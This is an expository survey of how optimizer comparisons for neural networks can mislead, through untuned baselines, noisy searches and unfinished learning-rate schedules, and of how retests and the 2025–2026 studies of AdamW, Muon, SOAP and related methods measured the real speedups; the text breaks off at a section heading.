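Researchers can tune both methods separately and still treat them unequally. Dahl and colleagues showed this by comparing AdamW with itself. They defined a narrow range of hyperparameters and a wide one that contained it, both of which looked reasonable in advance, and simulated a search of 20 random trials in each. The narrow range gave better results on all eight training tasks. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the median error was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the wide one.

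On a logarithmic scale, the narrow range covers 39% of the wide one for the learning rate and 25% for weight decay, so only about two of the 20 trials from the wide range fall inside the narrow range on both. If researchers tuned the AdamW baseline over the wide range and a renamed copy of AdamW over the narrow one, the copy would look like an improvement.

The number of tuning trials also matters. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) compared 15 optimizers on eight problems in 53,760 runs. They tested four learning-rate schedules, using either the default settings or 25, 50 or 75 tuning trials. Fifty trials improved the median result by about 3.4% over the defaults, and 75 trials plus a schedule improved it by about 5.2%. A researcher who tunes a new optimizer but leaves the baseline at its defaults can therefore expect a lead of a few percent from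 tuning alone.

With equal budgets, Schmidt and colleagues found that no optimizer was best overall. Rankings changed from problem to problem, and no newer method consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them. However, the problems were small, and none used a Transformer. The study also left out methods such as K-FAC and Shampoo, so it gives little indication of how matrix-preconditioned optimizers would have done.

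A search keeps the best of several noisy results, so part of any gain it finds is luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and the final loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. The best of the 20 runs will, on average, be 1.87σ below the mean. Xin estimated the seed noise in the smallest models at about 0.001 bits per byte, so luck alone could give a method with 20 trials a lead of 0.0019 over a baseline that ran once. That is most of the 0.0026 gap between the two methods after tuning. Rerunning the winning setting with new seeds corrects for this, and Schmidt and colleagues did so ten times for each winning setting.

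Choosing the target after the runs have finished can also create a false speedup. Loss curves often cross, so a researcher who has seen them can pick a target at which the new method is ahead. Even a target taken from an earlier paper can be unfair, because the earlier researchers may have wanted the lowest possible error and allowed plenty of steps. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on ResNet-50 twice, once for runs of 233,333 steps and once for runs of 186,666. The same hyperparameters performed best both times, and the median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. A researcher who used the longer run as the baseline could therefore report a 1.25x speedup in steps without changing the optimizer.

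### Optimizers that contain other optimizers

Some published optimizer rankings could not have resulted from thorough tuning. Gradient descent with momentum adds a fraction γ of the previous step to each new one. With γ = 0 it is plain gradient descent, so a complete search over the settings of momentum includes every possible run of plain gradient descent. If plain gradient descent still performs better by more than noise can explain, the search missed better settings for momentum.

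Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, turned this observation into a general argument. Optimizer A contains optimizer B if, whatever settings B has, A can imitate its updates to any desired accuracy with suitable settings of its own. Then

lowest loss over all settings of A ≤ lowest loss over all settings of B,

and the same holds for error rates or steps-to-target.

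Adam can be tuned to behave almost exactly like momentum. It divides each weight's average gradient by √v + ε, where √v is the typical size of that weight's gradient. Suppose √v is 0.001 for one weight and 0.1 for another. With ε at its usual value of 10^−8, the two divisors differ a hundredfold. With ε = 100, they are 100.001 and 100.1, which differ by only 0.1%. Adam then divides every average by nearly the same number, and a larger learning rate cancels the division. Fixing ε at 10^−8 rules out these settings, so Choi and colleagues treat Adam with a fixed ε as a different optimizer from Adam with a tuned one.

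Such settings might exist in theory but be too hard to find. Choi and colleagues therefore tuned six optimizers on four tasks, searching over all their hyperparameters and the learning-rate schedule. Each optimizer had its own search range, and each search took 10 to 100 trials, depending on the task. Within the error bars, no optimizer did worse than one of its special cases in final error or steps-to-target. The best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude. Differences between optimizers ranged from none on one image task to large on a Transformer language model, where Adam reached the target in 60% as many steps as momentum.

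Choi and colleagues also revisited two published rankings. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and similar methods gave worse test errors than plain gradient descent. Choi and colleagues ran the original code for one of the image tasks and reproduced the result when they tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019) had also tuned only the learning rate in *DeepOBS*, a collection of test problems for optimizers. With that tuning, Adam did worse than momentum on an image classifier, and plain gradient descent came first on a small language model trained on *War and Peace*. Full tuning reversed both results, putting Adam ahead of momentum and momentum ahead of plain gradient descent.

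The argument can expose a bad comparison, but it often cannot show which optimizer is better. For example, it cannot rank AdamW and Muon, because neither is a special case of the other. Choi and colleagues also used one batch size per task and chose the search ranges after preliminary runs, so their results partly depend on their experience of what works.

### Retests of published speedups

LARS and LAMB were two popular optimizers for large batches. They modify momentum and Adam, respectively, by rescaling each layer's update separately. Winning entries in MLPerf, a competition for fast training systems, used LARS with batches of 32,768 and 65,536 images. The rules allowed only momentum or LARS and limited which settings entrants could tune, so nobody had a strong reason to look for a better baseline.

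*A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) retuned Nesterov momentum, a standard variant of momentum, and compared it with LARS. Each optimizer had to train ResNet-50 to 75.9% accuracy in 2,512 steps with batches of 32,768. Over 50 runs each, both had a median accuracy of 75.97%. LARS reached the target in 35 runs and Nesterov momentum in 34.

Nado and colleagues later took a slightly simplified Nesterov configuration and changed only the shape of the warmup, which showed how much a shared schedule could have distorted the comparison.

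| Warmup | Nesterov momentum | LARS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.79% | 75.97% |
| Quadratic | 75.92% | 75.69% |

When LARS and Nesterov momentum both use a linear warmup, only LARS meets the target, but when both use a quadratic warmup, only Nesterov momentum does. Other details also mattered, such as leaving some parameters out of the regularisation. Nado and colleagues found these details by reading the code of the LARS entry, and doubt that they could have matched its result without them. When they allowed 6,000 steps, several optimizers passed the target with little tuning.

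The case for LAMB rested on results from training BERT, an early language model. LAMB's inventors had claimed that Adam could not match it at batch sizes above 16,384. Nado and colleagues found that the Adam baseline lacked the optimizer's standard correction for the first steps. Its learning rate also jumped when the decay began, because of a bug that had spread to more than 3,000 copies of the code. After they corrected and retuned the baseline, Adam scored 91.58 on a question-answering test, compared with LAMB's published 91.48, using batches of 32,768 and the same number of steps. They did not retune LAMB, so the result shows that Adam can match LAMB's published performance at this batch size, but not that it is better.

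Second-order optimizers have a similar history. In 2010, Martens showed that a method using curvature had a large advantage in training a network that compresses images, and training that network became a standard test for such methods. According to Dahl and colleagues, Amid and others found in 2022 that well-tuned methods with one scaling factor per weight came close to the second-order methods K-FAC and Shampoo on the same problem. Much of the early evidence for second-order methods came from comparisons with baselines that could have been stronger, though these methods may still give gains on other problems.

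Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested a wider set of methods on the language models BERT and T5. Layer dropping and layer stacking skip or postpone parts of the network, two other methods select the more useful training examples, and the last two, Lion and Sophia, are optimizers. Sophia uses an estimate of curvature, and its inventors had claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW. Kaddour and colleagues gave every method a budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours. To make times comparable across machines, they multiplied the number of steps by the time each step took on a reference machine. They also decayed the learning rate fully within each budget, which some of the original papers had not done for their baselines.

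Most of the gains disappeared. For T5, the researchers scored how well the model followed instructions after further training:

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (AdamW) | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking, which starts with a shallow network and copies its layers to make a deeper one, gave a real gain in short runs, but the gain disappeared by 24 hours. Sophia still showed no speedup on BERT when Kaddour and colleagues repeated the comparison without counting the time for its curvature estimates, so extra time per step does not explain its poor result.

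However, the results may understate how well Lion and Sophia can perform. Both were unstable in early tests, and Lion's average score on one set of BERT tasks had a standard deviation of 13.7 points across three seeds after six hours of training. That suggests poor settings or numerical problems, so the new methods may have been undertuned here, rather than the baseline. The models were also small, and no run lasted more than a day.

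### Whether tuning cost should count

Full tuning shows what an optimizer can achieve, but most users cannot run that many trials. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that an optimizer that works well after a few trials has a real advantage, and that comparing only the best results hides it. They treat an optimizer as an update rule and a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, and they require the distribution to be the same for every task. To score an optimizer, they take a large set of random trials, repeatedly draw K of them, and average the best result from each draw. This average is the quality a user can expect after K trials.

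On nine small tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the optimizer most likely to perform best at every tuning budget. Variants of gradient descent with momentum were about 20% worse at small budgets and 10% worse at large ones. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters was worse on average for classification tasks until the budget passed 16 trials, and remained 2% to 3% behind at the largest budgets. The inclusion argument assumes unlimited tuning, so these results limit its practical use without contradicting it. Teja S and colleagues object that Choi and colleagues chose a new search range for each task, which requires knowledge that a user with a new problem would not have.

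Extra tuning matters less when the user can reuse the settings across many runs. Suppose a new method has a speedup of 1.10 but needs 20 extra tuning trials, each using 1% of the baseline run's compute. The main run uses 0.91 times the baseline's compute and the trials add 0.20, for a total of 1.11, which is more than the baseline. If ten runs share the same settings, the trials add only 0.02 to each, and the total falls to 0.93. AlgoPerf, the benchmark that Dahl and colleagues built, accounts for tuning by limiting the number of trials available to each entry.

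Even when the compute used for tuning is counted, a fair test gives both methods the same practical tuning procedure instead of comparing them at one arbitrary shared setting. For large models, that usually means tuning small ones and extrapolating, and Xin's data allow a rough version of this test. Compared with tuning at the largest size, extrapolating the best weight decay from the two smaller sizes raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte with constant decay and 0.0020 with Muon-SW. Muon-SW was therefore no easier to tune this way, although the shared setting's excessive weight decay had hurt it less. With the extrapolated values, it would still have led by 0.0045 bits per byte, compared with 0.0051 when both methods were tuned at the largest size.

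## Controlled comparisons of optimizers for language models

In September 2025, two groups published large comparisons of optimizers for language models, and both tuned AdamW as well as the optimizers they compared it with. Wen and colleagues measured speedups at several model sizes and run lengths. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) covered a wider range of batch sizes. Both groups found that some newer optimizers beat a well-tuned AdamW, but they disagree about which ones.

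### A search in three stages

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion are matrix-preconditioned. NAdamW, MARS and Cautious are AdamW variants designed to make each update less noisy, while Lion and Adam-mini are designed to use less memory. Sophia divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of its curvature. The models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and most runs used Chinchilla ratios of 1, 2, 4 or 8. The researchers judged each run by its final validation loss on C4, a standard collection of web text.

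Searching every hyperparameter at every size would have taken too much compute, so the researchers narrowed the search as the models grew. In the first stage, they started from settings close to the published ones and listed several values for each hyperparameter. AdamW had eight hyperparameters, including the learning rate, warmup length and batch size. They changed one at a time, kept any change that lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They did this for the three smaller models at a ratio of 1, and for the smallest model at 2, 4 and 8.

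For AdamW on the 300-million-parameter model, the search began at a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps lowered the loss to 3.282, and then halving the batch to about half a million tokens lowered it to 3.263. At this size, the total improvement is about what training on a quarter more tokens would give. With the smaller batch and only 1,000 warmup steps, the run diverged. A search that changes one setting at a time can miss improvements that require two changes together, so the local optimum it finds may not be the best overall.

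The second stage covered the 300- and 520-million-parameter models at the higher ratios. Here the researchers tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted between settings in the first stage. A hyperparameter could stay fixed if one value had come within 0.0064 of the best loss in every setting. AdamW still had four to tune (learning rate, weight decay, warmup and batch size), but Muon had only the learning rate.

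For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the researchers predicted the settings from the smaller ones. They fitted the best value of each hyperparameter h to

h(N, D) = αN^(−A) · D^(−B) + β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To check the prediction, they ran a full first-stage search for AdamW at this size and a ratio of 1. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

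### How large the speedups are

Wen and colleagues converted final losses into token-equivalent speedups by fitting a curve to AdamW's losses at each model size. On the smallest model at a ratio of 8, AdamW's final loss was 3.262 and Muon's was 3.240. A curve through AdamW's losses at ratios 1 to 8 reaches 3.240 at a ratio of about 11, so Muon's token-equivalent speedup is 11 / 8, or about 1.38.

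This calculation extrapolates the curve beyond the runs used to fit it. The researchers later trained AdamW at a ratio of 16 and got 3.207, lower than the 3.219 the curve predicts. Interpolating between the two measured runs gives a speedup of about 1.3.

The table lists final losses at a ratio of 8.

| Parameters | AdamW | NAdamW | Muon | SOAP | Kron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.262 | 3.251 | 3.240 | 3.240 | 3.239 |
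| 300 million | 3.043 | 3.039 | 3.032 | 3.030 | 3.031 |
| 520 million | 2.913 | 2.907 | 2.900 | 2.899 | 2.900 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.748 | 2.749 | not run |

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, although published claims mostly ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On models with up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-preconditioned optimizers were around 1.3 times as fast. Optimizers that treat each weight separately averaged less than 1.2 times, and Lion and Adam-mini roughly matched AdamW.

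The largest speedup fell from 1.4 times for the smallest model to about 1.1 times for the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP had almost no advantage over NAdamW, which differs from AdamW only in how it averages recent gradients. The gain also did not appear in ten downstream tests of reading and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%.

The speedup of 1.1 is uncertain because it rests on a loss difference of 0.004, barely more than the 0.003 that the researchers ignored in their search. An error of 0.003 in either direction would put the speedup anywhere from 1.02 to 1.19. The researchers checked their predicted settings only for AdamW. With its predicted settings, SOAP ended at a loss of 2.940 at a ratio of 1, well behind AdamW's 2.905, but it beat AdamW at every higher ratio. Poor settings are a likely explanation for SOAP's result at a ratio of 1, and they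 may account for some of the decline in speedup with model size. However, Wen and colleagues again measured a gain of about 10% for Muon in their 2026 follow-up, which used a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. These runs can't show whether the decline continues in larger models.

The best optimizer also changed with the Chinchilla ratio. At a ratio of 1, Muon led on all three smaller models, and on the smallest its loss was 0.023 below SOAP's. At a ratio of 8, SOAP and Kron had caught up. Wen and colleagues say that both overtook Muon, and suggest that the running averages of squared gradients in SOAP and Kron help more in long runs. Muon clearly lost its lead, but the gaps at a ratio of 8 are 0.002 or less, so the new ranking is unclear. At a ratio of 16, SOAP led Muon by only 0.001 on both models tested.

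### Where the larger claims came from

Many claims of a twofold speedup relied on an AdamW baseline with a low learning rate. Several papers had copied a peak learning rate of 0.0006 from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that tuning this rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

Moonshot AI reported a twofold speedup for Muon. Its AdamW baseline used learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009 for models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues found that AdamW did better with higher rates. The inventors of SOAP tuned their baseline separately, and their claim held up best. They reported a 1.4-fold speedup, and Wen and colleagues measured 1.2- to 1.3-fold on the two middle-sized models.

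Using the same settings for every optimizer would have made the comparison unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Kron beat AdamW only with the stronger weight decay, so a researcher who used the conventional 0.1 for both would have concluded that Kron was worse.

### Why only finished runs can be compared

Suppose optimizers A and B train the same model, and both keep the learning rate at its peak for 80% of the run before lowering it to zero. A learns faster than B but makes the weights fluctuate more. These fluctuations raise the measured loss above what it would be without them, and this extra loss shrinks as the learning rate falls.

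| Share of run completed | Learning rate | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | peak | 3.10 + 0.20 = 3.30 | 3.16 + 0.08 = 3.24 |
| 80% | peak | 3.02 + 0.20 = 3.22 | 3.09 + 0.08 = 3.17 |
| 90% | half of peak | 3.00 + 0.10 = 3.10 | 3.07 + 0.04 = 3.11 |
| 100% | zero | 2.99 | 3.06 |

Optimizer B has a lower loss than optimizer A for most of the run. At the 80% mark, A has just reached a loss of 3.22, which B passed at about 59%, so B appears to be nearly 1.4 times as fast. But fluctuations raise both losses at this stage, A's more than B's. When the learning rate falls, this extra loss disappears, and A finishes with a loss 0.07 lower than B's.

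Because curves can cross in this way, Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only final losses. They argue that Moonshot's comparison of Muon and AdamW on mixture-of-experts models may have favored Muon considerably because the models' learning rates had not fully decayed. Comparing losses before the learning rate has fully decayed can also hide a real gain. In the follow-up, Wen and colleagues tested Hyperball, which fixes the size of weight matrices instead of applying weight decay. Runs with Hyperball were slightly behind at first and overtook the others as the learning rate decayed.

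A related error is to compare a finished run with an unfinished one. *ARO*, a 2026 paper on matrix-preconditioned optimizers, warns that in many comparisons of how quickly optimizers reach a target loss, the new optimizer completes its learning-rate decay earlier than AdamW does. In the example above, a run of optimizer A planned to end at the 80% mark would finish near 3.02, while the longer run is at 3.22 at that point. The shorter run would look better even though the optimizer is the same. Avoiding this error requires a separate AdamW run with a complete schedule for every training length, which is why Wen and colleagues trained one for each Chinchilla ratio.

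### Smaller batches and longer runs

Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 hours of processor time. They compared eleven methods, among them AdamW, SOAP, MARS, Lion and Sophia, and the runs varied widely in size, batch and length:

| Model | Tokens per batch | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 16,000 to 262,000 | 1 to 33.6 billion |
| 210 million | 131,000 | 1 to 16.8 billion |
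| 583 million | 2 million | 13 billion |
| 720 million | 1 million | about 8 to 48 billion |
| 520 million (mixture of experts) | 131,000 | 5.5 and 44 billion |

For each model and batch size, the researchers tuned every optimizer on runs close to a Chinchilla ratio of 1 and generally kept those settings for runs of other lengths. This takes less compute than the search by Wen and colleagues, but it can put an optimizer at a disadvantage if its best settings change in longer runs.

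AdEMAMix, which Wen and colleagues did not test, did best overall. It modifies AdamW by keeping two running averages of the gradient, a fast one and a slow one:

w ← w − η · (m_fast + α · m_slow) / (√v + ε),

with weight decay applied separately. The slow average retains information from thousands of earlier steps, and the fast one lets the optimizer respond to recent changes.

With the smallest batches, of 16,000 tokens, a version of Muon led in the shortest runs and AdEMAMix led in longer ones. MARS, Lion and Signum, which uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, did poorly. All three improved greatly with batches of 131,000 tokens. At 262,000, MARS came second to AdEMAMix. These two also led by a clear margin on the 720-million-parameter model with batches of a million tokens. Lion and Signum fell behind again on that model, so large batches alone were not enough to make them competitive.

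MARS adjusts each gradient by adding a multiple of its change since the last step, then applies AdamW's update to the result. This is meant to cancel some of the noise, but the gradients at the two steps come from different batches, so their difference is noisy too. That may explain why MARS needs large batches.

SOAP's results depended on the length of the run and the training settings. On the 720-million-parameter model, it beat AdamW up to a Chinchilla ratio of 1, but AdamW overtook it in longer training. On the 583-million-parameter model, Semenov and colleagues found SOAP ahead of AdamW under settings close to those in the original SOAP paper. They then used stronger weight decay, lowered the final learning rate from 10% to 1% of the peak, and removed an extra term from the loss. Both optimizers improved, and AdamW took the lead. In a separate timing test on one processor, SOAP slowed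 down more than any other optimizer as models grew.

Muon's performance depended heavily on weight decay. The original version doesn't apply weight decay to the matrices it updates, but a later version, which Semenov and colleagues call D-Muon, does. D-Muon did much better at all three model sizes where they compared the two. A benchmark that includes only the original version would therefore understate how well Muon can perform.

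### Retuning the averages for longer runs

Adam's average of squared gradients covers roughly 1 / (1 − β₂) steps, which is 20 steps at the common value of β₂ = 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW did better with β₂ = 0.999 when they trained the 124-million-parameter model on 16.8 billion tokens, and they recommend raising β₂ as runs get longer.

In runs of 256,000 steps, whether AdEMAMix or SOAP won depended on β₃, which sets the length of AdEMAMix's slow average. SOAP won when β₃ was 0.999, the value found in short runs. Raising β₃ to 0.9999, which extends the average from about 1,000 steps to 10,000, put AdEMAMix back ahead. Retuning SOAP's β₂ made almost no difference. SOAP also beat AdEMAMix in the longer run on the mixture-of-experts model, but the researchers had not retuned the averages there and suspect that doing so would reverse the result.

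The AdamW baseline in the other study might therefore have done better with a higher β₂. Wen and colleagues report results for values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, and 0.98 was best in every search. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, going from 0.95 to 0.98 lowered the loss by 0.004, which equals Muon's entire lead over AdamW at a ratio of 8. The best Muon runs also often used the highest values tested, so it is unclear which optimizer would gain more from a wider search. Runs with large batches also take fewer steps, which reduces the need for a long average.

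### Why the two studies disagree

The two rankings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different sets of optimizers. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, which ranked first in Semenov and colleagues' study, and Semenov and colleagues did not test NAdamW, Kron or Scion. The main conflict is over MARS, which beat Muon and SOAP on the larger dense model in one study and lost to both in the other.

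Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to batch size. Their tuned batches contained at least 400,000 tokens, while those in the most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues contained about 16,000 or 131,000. Methods that average out gradient noise do better with small batches, and matrix-preconditioned optimizers do better with large ones. The hardware partly determined the batch sizes. Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's TPU chips, which need large batches to run efficiently, whereas Semenov and colleagues mostly trained on one to eight GPUs.

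MARS still won on the 720-million-parameter model, where Semenov and colleagues used a million tokens per batch, so batch size can't explain that result. Wen and colleagues point to tuning instead. They found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked best on their 520-million-parameter model, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models and not retuned for every optimizer. Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's learning rate separately from the rate for AdamW, which handles the remaining weights.

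These explanations are plausible, but neither group tested them by running the other's setup. The studies also differed in training data and sequence length, which was 4,096 tokens in one and 512 in the other. Other benchmarks give some support to the matrix-preconditioned optimizers. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) cites one by Schaipp in which Muon and SOAP reached substantially lower losses than AdamW on diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. This result does not show how Muon and SOAP would compare with a well-tuned MARS or AdEMAMix on language models.

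### What became of Sophia's twofold speedup

Leaving out weight decay, Sophia's update is

w ← w − η · clip(m / max(γh, ε), 1).

Here m is the average gradient, h is a running estimate of the curvature for each weight, and γ scales that estimate. Clipping keeps each result between −1 and 1, so a tiny or negative curvature estimate can't cause a huge step. Sophia updates h only every several steps to save computation. Like Adam, it rescales each weight's update separately.

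Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 retest, Hall, Liang and Ma, had helped to invent Sophia. Wen and colleagues note that the original comparison did tune AdamW's peak learning rate, but the software did not fully shuffle the training text, so the examples that each machine processed were correlated. This made high learning rates unstable, and the best value for AdamW was no more than 0.0006. With full shuffling, AdamW can use a much higher learning rate. The original researchers had therefore tuned the baseline properly for incompletely shuffled data, but the result did not carry over to fully shuffled data. Several later papers, including those on MARS and Cautious, used a similar baseline and also reported twofold speedups.

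In the retest, Sophia had no significant speedup on models below about half a billion parameters. It tended to perform worse than AdamW in the smallest runs, but slightly outperformed it as the model or the amount of data grew. Kaddour and colleagues had also found no speedup, possibly because of poor settings.

Semenov and colleagues had more trouble with Sophia. With batches of 16,000 tokens, it diverged in runs beyond a Chinchilla ratio of 1, even at reduced learning rates. With 131,000 tokens, it diverged shortly after 130,000 steps. On the 720-million-parameter model, it could beat AdamW in runs of 8,000 steps but did much worse in longer ones. They also found that the published formula differed slightly from the inventors' code. The formula takes the larger of ε and the curvature term, while the code adds them. They followed the code.

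The two 2025 studies estimated curvature differently and used different batch sizes, so a flaw in one version of Sophia is unlikely to explain both results. A small gain in larger models remains possible, but neither study found a gain near a factor of two.

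## Whether optimizer gains survive in larger models

Wen and colleagues (2025) found that matrix-preconditioned optimizers such as Muon had a speedup over AdamW that fell from 1.4 times in their smallest model to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. If the decline continues, these optimizers will save little in the largest and most expensive runs. But the decline may come from the settings rather than the optimizers. Most groups can't afford to tune a large model thoroughly, so they use a rule to choose its settings from those of smaller models, and a rule that suits AdamW can be wrong for Muon.

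### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Researchers call this practice hyperparameter transfer. The best-known rule for it is μP (maximal update parameterization), which requires a training step to change each layer's outputs by about the same amount regardless of the network's width, meaning the number of inputs and outputs per layer.

Under this requirement, Adam's learning rate has to fall as the network gets wider. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η. These changes tend to line up with the layer's inputs, so in a layer with d inputs they add up to a change of about ηd in each output. If d doubles, η has to halve. Muon sets every singular value of its update to 1, so at any width a step changes the length of the output vector by at most η times the length of the input vector. For a square matrix, Muon's best learning rate should therefore stay the same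 as the width grows.

Weight decay needs a rule too. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that the fraction by which each step shrinks the weights, ηλ, should be inversely proportional to the width. This has different consequences for the two optimizers when the width doubles:

| | AdamW | Muon |
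|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | halve | keep |
| Fraction removed per step, ηλ | halve | halve |
| Weight decay λ | keep | halve |

Researchers commonly keep the weight decay coefficient λ at 0.1 for every model size, which happens to work for AdamW but is too high for Muon in wide models.

Qiu and colleagues tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a model with 190 million parameters. They then used the rules to transfer those settings to larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and trained each on 20 tokens per parameter. All three matrix-preconditioned optimizers kept a compute-efficiency gain of about 1.4 over AdamW at every size. When the settings stayed the same as the models grew, the gain shrank quickly. With AdamW's rule, which makes the learning rate and the decay fraction inversely proportional to width, Muon's gain fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters. Halving or doubling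 the transferred settings did not lower the loss for any of the four optimizers, so the AdamW baseline was probably close to its best.

The same mistake could explain the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They fitted formulas for how the best settings change with model size instead of reusing small-model settings. But their tolerance for fixing a setting early in the search was 0.0064 in loss, which is larger than Muon's lead over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and weight decay was among the settings they fixed for Muon. A poor weight decay could have hidden a good part of Muon's advantage. Qiu and colleagues copied the model shapes of the earlier study but used different data and smaller batches, so their result makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

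Their measurements count only the computation for running the network and finding gradients, not the optimizer's own computation. They also trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is more than their estimate of the best ratio for either optimizer on their data (9.6 for Adam and 7.4 for Muon), so the comparison may slightly understate Muon's gain.

μP itself also needed repairs. Its derivation assumes an extremely wide network, and at realistic widths the best learning rates for SOAP and some versions of Shampoo still drifted. Qiu and colleagues removed most of the drift by splitting each matrix into blocks of fixed size, or by dividing each update by its largest singular value. They warn that the learning-rate rule may need a further correction if the width changes more than tenfold.

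### Hyperball

Wen and colleagues took a different route in 2026 and removed weight decay altogether. Since only the direction of many weight matrices affects the output, what matters is how far each step turns them. Suppose the weights have length R (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), and each update has length U before multiplication by η and is roughly perpendicular to the weights. Each step adds η²U² to the squared length, while weight decay removes about 2ηλR². The two balance when

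R² = ηU² / (2λ), so each step turns the weights by about ηU / R = √(2ηλ).

Momentum changes the constant, but once a run has settled, the speed of turning still depends on the product ηλ, so λ acts as part of the learning rate. Wen and colleagues checked this with two AdamW runs that had the same ηλ, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training losses were nearly the same, although the weight matrices they measured were about twice as large in the second run.

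Hyperball sets the speed of turning directly. It rescales the update u from any optimizer to the length of the weights, takes the step, and restores the original length:

W′ = W − η · R · u / ‖u‖
W ← R · W′ / ‖W′‖.

A learning rate of 0.01 then moves the weights by 1% of their length at every step, whatever the model's size. In tests on networks with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, about 3 with AdamW and about 4 with ordinary Muon.

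At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a token-equivalent speedup of 20% to 30%, which grew with the length of the run. Ordinary Muon gained about 10%. In their abstract, Wen and colleagues describe the 20% to 30% as a speedup over "weight decay baselines", but they calculated it from AdamW's scaling curve, so the gain over ordinary Muon is only about 9% to 18%.

The result also does not settle whether Muon's own advantage survives. Hyperball can improve Adam as well, so some of the 20% to 30% gain comes from fixing the length of the weights and would be available without Muon. Isolating Muon's advantage requires comparing it with Adam when both use Hyperball. In the largest test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW run, but the researchers chose the settings of both runs by hand, so the difference may partly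 reflect those choices.

Hägele and colleagues also fix the length of each weight matrix, but add a learned scale for every row and column. With Muon, their method reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute on mixture-of-experts models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, of which 810 million are active. They transferred the settings of AdamW and ordinary Muon using a published rule they had not verified for their models. For their own method, they briefly compared two ways of reducing the learning rate in longer runs and kept the better one. Some of the twofold saving may therefore come from better transfer of settings.

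### HyperP

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) disputes the claim that Hyperball's learning rate carries over to deeper networks. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, so small changes accumulate. Suppose there are L layers and the network multiplies each output by 1/√L to keep the total stable. One step then changes the total by up to about

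L · (1/√L) · η = √L · η.

The learning rate has to fall as 1/√L to keep this constant. Without this correction, the best rate for Muon with Hyperball fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24. With it, the best rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. The networks in these experiments grew wider as they grew deeper, whereas Wen and colleagues held the width at 128 and arranged the normalization layers differently. These differences may explain why the results disagree. The correction did not noticeably improve the best loss at any depth, but it allows a rate tuned on a small model to be used on a larger one.

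The paper combines this correction with two other rules under the name HyperP. The first keeps the learning rate the same at every width. The second lowers it with the number of training tokens T as T^(−0.32), so a run with 16 times as many tokens needs 41% of the learning rate. The second rule is based on runs of 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens on a model with 208 million parameters, and has no theory behind it.

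In the main experiment, the researchers tuned each method once at 208 million parameters, then scaled it up to 3.8 billion. At the largest budget, about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, Muon with Hyperball and HyperP had 1.58 times the compute efficiency of ordinary Muon. Without HyperP's rules, Muon with Hyperball had only 0.70 times. Scaling the settings differently therefore changed the same optimizer's efficiency by a factor of about 2.3, far more than the difference between 1.1 and 1.4.

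This sensitivity is also a reason to doubt the 1.58 figure. At 208 million parameters, after a search over learning rate and weight decay, ordinary Muon reached a loss of 2.479 and the Hyperball version 2.475, so the two optimizers were nearly equal. The scaling rules for the ordinary Muon baseline adjust for width and depth but not for the number of tokens, which grew about 18-fold. If ordinary Muon also needs a lower learning rate in longer runs, its rate was too high in the largest models, and part of the 1.58 comes from a poorly scaled baseline. The experiment did not include AdamW.

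### A theory in which the gain grows

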